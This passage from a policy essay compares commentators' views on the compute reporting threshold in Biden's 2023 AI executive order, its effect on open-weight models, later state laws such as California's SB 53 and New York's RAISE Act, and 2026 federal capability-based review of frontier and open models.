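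He also defended the level of the threshold, arguing that a lower one would have seemed unreasonable and met more resistance, and that a higher one would have had too little effect. He thought GPT-4 was probably below 10^26 and that the next generation of models would probably exceed it. Mowshowitz also quoted Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the governance of computing power, who calculated that the threshold for clusters corresponded to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Heim knew of no public information about an H100 cluster that large.

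Mowshowitz thought the order's definition of AI was poor and might cover simple automated devices while missing systems that set their own objectives. He would not have insisted on a minimum of tens of billions of parameters, because he could imagine a model with 13 billion becoming dangerous. He also expected the government might have to lower the threshold as training methods improved. In 2024 Lambert also pointed to capable small models and better methods, but he took them as reasons to distrust thresholds altogether.

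Mowshowitz saw no immediate threat to open models. He joked that their developers could comply by emailing the government to say they had protected the weights by posting them on a file-sharing network. But he wanted more than reports from developers, and hoped the order would prepare the way for controls on computing power. He would also have supported a ban on releasing weights that needed to be secure. He agreed that a slide towards heavier regulation was the right thing for opponents to worry about.

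Lambert took no public position on the threshold in November 2023. By July 2024, he disagreed with Mowshowitz about the threshold and about regulating applications.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, defended compute thresholds as the light-touch option because they exempted developers below them. A rule for an application applies to any company that offers it, including a startup with a small model. The thresholds exempted Lambert's own laboratory. Hammond's argument does not address Lambert's later concern for small groups that build on large companies' weights. But it applies better to the order than to California's bill, because the order did not restrict releases.

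### Tim O'Reilly's complaint that the order asked too little

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who had signed the Mozilla statement, objected that the threshold spared too many models. He first reacted to the White House's announcement, before he had seen the full text. O'Reilly (2023), in *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, called the order "a great piece of work" but wanted companies to disclose much more than the results of red-team tests. He wanted to know:

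- what data they trained on;
- how they detected and measured misuse;
- what they did with users' data and complaints;
- how well their measures against known risks worked;
- how much energy they used.

He suggested that a body like the one that sets American accounting standards could oversee these disclosures.

After reading the order, O'Reilly added a much more negative update. He wrote that the order's reporting rules would not affect ChatGPT or Google's Bard, because they covered only models trained with "orders of magnitude" more compute than any current one. He concluded that the big AI companies had "hit a home run" by persuading the government to worry about distant dangers and ignore present ones. ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order* estimated that the threshold was only about five times GPT-4's training compute, so "orders of magnitude" was an exaggeration. But if that estimate is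 right, O'Reilly was correct that the rules did not cover ChatGPT.

O'Reilly and Sinofsky both thought the order favored large companies, but for incompatible reasons. Sinofsky expected it to burden their smaller competitors, while O'Reilly thought it required too little of the large companies. O'Reilly's explanation fits the interim rules better, because those rules didn't require small developers to report anything or large ones to report on their existing products.

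Narayanan and colleagues also criticised the "glaring absence" of transparency requirements. Lambert did not mention this gap in his note. The model specifications he proposed in September 2024 would have included no information about training data, the first item on O'Reilly's list.

### The positions compared

| | Is compute an acceptable trigger? | Did the order threaten open models? | Who stood to gain? |
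|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | A poor guide to individual models, but the reports could be useful together | Not as written | Academic researchers and smaller developers |
| Surman and François | Took no position | No, but other proposals did | Smaller companies, if regulators promoted competition |
| Letter to Biden | Objected to the broad definition behind the threshold | Yes | Large companies |
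| Ng | No, regulate applications | Yes | Large companies |
| Sinofsky | No, fixed limits become obsolete | Yes | Established companies and foreign rivals |
| Mowshowitz | Yes, he knew of no workable alternative | Not yet, but he would support some later limits | The government, which would learn who was training large models |
| Hammond | Yes, as the light-touch option | Not those below the threshold | Developers below the threshold |
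| O'Reilly | Not at a level that missed existing services | Did not discuss it | Large AI companies |
| Lambert, November 2023 | Did not say | Parts could help and parts could hurt | Did not say |

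## Where the views conflict and what the evidence shows

In November 2023 both sides were largely guessing, because no publicly known model had crossed 10^26 operations and nobody knew how Commerce would use its power to change that figure. Developers have since released models that are relevant to the argument, and two states and the federal government have tried other triggers.

### Does training compute track dangerous capability?

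Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Her essay appeared in July 2024, the same month as Lambert's post on SB 1047.

Hooker's main evidence was that small models keep overtaking large ones. She used two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to compare models with more than 13 billion parameters against the best model below that size. More and more of the large models scored below the best small one. For example, Falcon 180B scored well below Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Hooker attributed this to cleaner training data and better methods, including techniques that developers apply after the main training run.

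But comparing parameters exaggerates the gap in compute. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the standard formula, Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama-3 used 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as much. Llama-3 was also seven months newer. Hooker's comparison shows that the compute needed for a given score falls quickly over time. It is weaker evidence against using compute to rank models of the same age. A leaderboard score also doesn't measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

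Some of Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10^26, or the European Union's 10^25, over any other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so they could not have justified the choice either. She also pointed out that no deployed model met the American threshold at the time, while known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised data, already occurred in far smaller models. She proposed keeping thresholds but resetting them automatically to a percentile of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk.

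Dean Ball had made an economic argument that spring in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks by the capital they hold, which works fairly well because banks want to grow. Compute is a cost, and AI companies want to use less of it for the same result even without regulation. Ball thought this left regulators with two bad choices. If they raised the threshold to keep up with the largest models, it would cover only the biggest companies, which already tested their models, and smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities unobserved. If they left it at 10^26, falling prices would eventually bring much of the industry under oversight. He still accepted reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, to give policymakers some peace of mind. Biden's order required something close to that, so Ball's essay is mainly an argument against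 heavier rules.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, accepts many of the critics' premises, including that compute is an imprecise guide to harm and that better algorithms will erode any fixed threshold. It argues that a threshold should serve as a first filter, used to choose which models to test more closely, not to decide whether they are dangerous. Compute works for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and an official can verify it afterwards. A compute threshold also leaves out nearly all small companies and academics.

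This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, since they would pass the next test. But any dangerous model below the threshold would never be given that test, so the institute wants governments to update the number. Its article cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations in December 2026 would match one trained with 10^26 when Biden signed the order.

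The proposed ways of updating a threshold can move it in opposite directions. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it as algorithms improved, so that it would still cover models with the same level of capability. Hooker's percentile threshold would rise whenever developers trained larger models, so that it continued to cover the largest ones. A government has to choose between these aims, and Biden's order did not specify which it was meant to serve.

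DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known test of the 10^26 figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its weights in December 2024, and in the company's own tests the model matched leading American models such as GPT-4o on many benchmarks. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

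DeepSeek's training compute was about 3% of the 10^26 threshold. With the same architecture, it would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Later Chinese open-weight models used similar amounts of compute, according to the figures their developers published for the main training run.

| Open-weight model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
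|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8% |

The models that Epoch AI estimates to be above 10^26, such as xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, were closed when they came out.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer could come close to the best public models with a small fraction of the compute that triggered a report. Its good scores in mathematics and coding are not evidence that it meets the order's definition, so they don't show that the threshold missed a dangerous model. Compute still matters, because a company with DeepSeek's methods and thirty times its compute would expect to train a better model.

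The same model is a check on Lambert's claim that compute is hard to measure. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours of chip time for the main run. An official who multiplied those hours by the chips' peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, would get 1.9 × 10^25, which is nearly six times too high. Lambert was right that this method is unreliable, but even the inflated total is less than a fifth of the threshold.

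Deciding which compute to count has proved the more serious difficulty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates include only the final pretraining run. The European Union also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The difference mattered little while training after the pretraining stage used little compute. But in July 2025, xAI reported using about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, so a rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about half the total.

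Lambert's substitution argument holds up well as a forecast of engineering. DeepSeek used sparse training and distilled reasoning ability into V3 from another of its own models. Such methods made the threshold a worse proxy, but DeepSeek didn't need them to evade it, because the order placed no reporting duty on a Chinese company training on its own machines. The company had other reasons to save compute, including American export controls on chips.

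### Did the threshold harm open developers?

No developer of open-weight models is publicly known to have reported a model under the order. The largest open-weight model released while the order was in force was Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was 38% of the threshold of 10^26 operations. The reporting duty also covered planned training, but Behemoth, the bigger model that Meta previewed in April 2025, would not have reached the threshold either. With 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to about 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

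Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100 chips. That is twice the number that Lennart Heim had calculated would trigger the order's reporting rule for clusters. If those chips were in one data centre, Meta had to report the cluster to the government, whatever it trained there, and could easily afford to do so.

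The order could still have done harm if it had led to restrictions, as the signatories of the 2023 letter feared. But in July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran the order's consultation on open weights, found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions for good. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting and evaluating evidence, and act only if the evaluation called for it. The agency also wanted officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models and existing technology. Lambert asked for much the same test that November. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so the order had evidently not deterred the largest American open developer from publishing weights.

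State legislators have since kept the order's compute threshold and added criteria for company size. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a question Biden's order left open. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year.

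The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which directly addressed one of Lambert's objections. When Governor Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

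Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm behind the 2023 letter, favours revenue thresholds. It argues that revenue is a better sign of whether a company can afford to comply with regulation than compute or training cost, because a young company may spend most of its investors' money on one training run and still have no compliance department. The firm invests in companies that would benefit from revenue thresholds, including Mistral, but its reasoning about ability to pay is sound.

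Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Developers earn little directly from weights that people download for free, so a revenue test could exempt a small laboratory with a very capable model. The test would not exempt Meta, so it does not address Lambert's fear that liability would discourage large companies from releasing weights. SB 53 eases that fear because it mostly requires disclosure and does not make developers liable for what others build on their weights.

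### Would a capability threshold suit open models better?

If compute is a poor proxy, the obvious alternative is to test what models can do. President Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did this and did not mention training compute. It told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The order's provisions for voluntarily sharing models before release applied only to those models. The order stated that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorised mandatory licensing.

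Officials used firmer tools that same month. After reports that users had got past a model's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). In July, CNBC reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

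Lambert published *6 months to live for open models* against this background on 12 July 2026. He wrote that he had seen many campaigns against open models, but this was the first where the government already had a working precedent, from its treatment of closed models. He thought the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and he expected it within six months. He thought the trigger would be an open model as capable as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had at first kept from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities.

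Lambert expected the permitted level of capability to rise much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their owners have better lobbyists. He also doubted that a ban would work. Unless China banned the same models, criminals could still download them while American companies lost access. He wanted an American company to release a comparable open model quickly, so that the debate would stop being about China.

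He had a point about the asymmetry, and it does not depend on lobbying. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June and restore them later, which a developer that has published weights cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute makes this argument in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes the misuse risk from open release of a highly cyber-capable model as persistent and irreversible. A cautious official therefore has to settle every doubt about an open model before release, which is likely to cause delay. A classified benchmark also makes planning harder, because a developer has to ask whether a model is covered under Trump's order, whereas it could work out in advance whether a model would cross the threshold in Biden's.

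Some developers of open models would still prefer a capability test, because their models would pass. According to a report that Lambert quotes, a representative of Reflection AI, an American company that planned to release open models, argued at a meeting on 9 June for exemptions based on what open-source models could do.

So far the government has not done what Lambert predicted. On 4 August officials showed companies the voluntary framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models and stated that it did not restrict open models after release. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies the framework might later include open-weight models, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said that a jump in capability could bring them under review. The White House has kept the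 text private. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Federal pressure on open weights since July has mainly concerned Chinese models, and officials have treated it as a separate matter. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that restricting their use was "an access and procurement fight". In July officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Commerce had also looked at putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to access their technology. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) noted that it had not done so by mid-October. In November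 Reuters reported, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), that officials were considering a milder measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Lambert's six months run until 12 January 2027, but officials have moved away from banning Chinese models and towards discouraging their use.

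Whether they should do more depends partly on how much harm a very capable open model causes, and Lambert had been waiting for evidence of that since 2024. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, he admitted in Interconnects AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model of that kind was a "more nuanced" case than earlier scares. By early autumn he was more confident. He judged that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month, had reached the level of Mythos, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April.

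People in the industry used the name "Black October" for the run of disclosures that followed, which revealed critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and wrote that he largely stood by it, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that some safety advocates had reasonably described a period of instability without predicting disaster. He still thought others had exaggerated. He cited an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert took the experiment to show that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, because an attacker would still have to get victims to the site.

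The October disclosures do not prove him wrong, because a disclosure means that somebody, often a defender, found a flaw. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, had argued in July, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. But he also observed that attackers can strip the safety training from open models and fine-tune them for attack, which makes open models more useful to criminals than closed ones.

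The quiet month after GLM-5.3 does not settle Lambert's claim about April, because it is evidence about releasing such a model after a delay and much weaker evidence about releasing one immediately. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws, and they had months to do so before GLM-5.3 appeared. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders this time to prepare. A leak in April would have removed that time.

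GLM-5.3 also shows how differently compute and capability thresholds treat open models. Training its predecessor, GLM-5, took 6.8 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of Biden's 10^26 threshold. If GLM-5.3 used a similar amount, a rule with that threshold would not have covered it, even if its developer were American. A capability threshold set at the level of Mythos would have covered it, if Lambert's assessment of GLM-5.3 is right. Safety advocates can fairly say the compute threshold failed here, but it was the more permissive rule for developers who want to publish weights.
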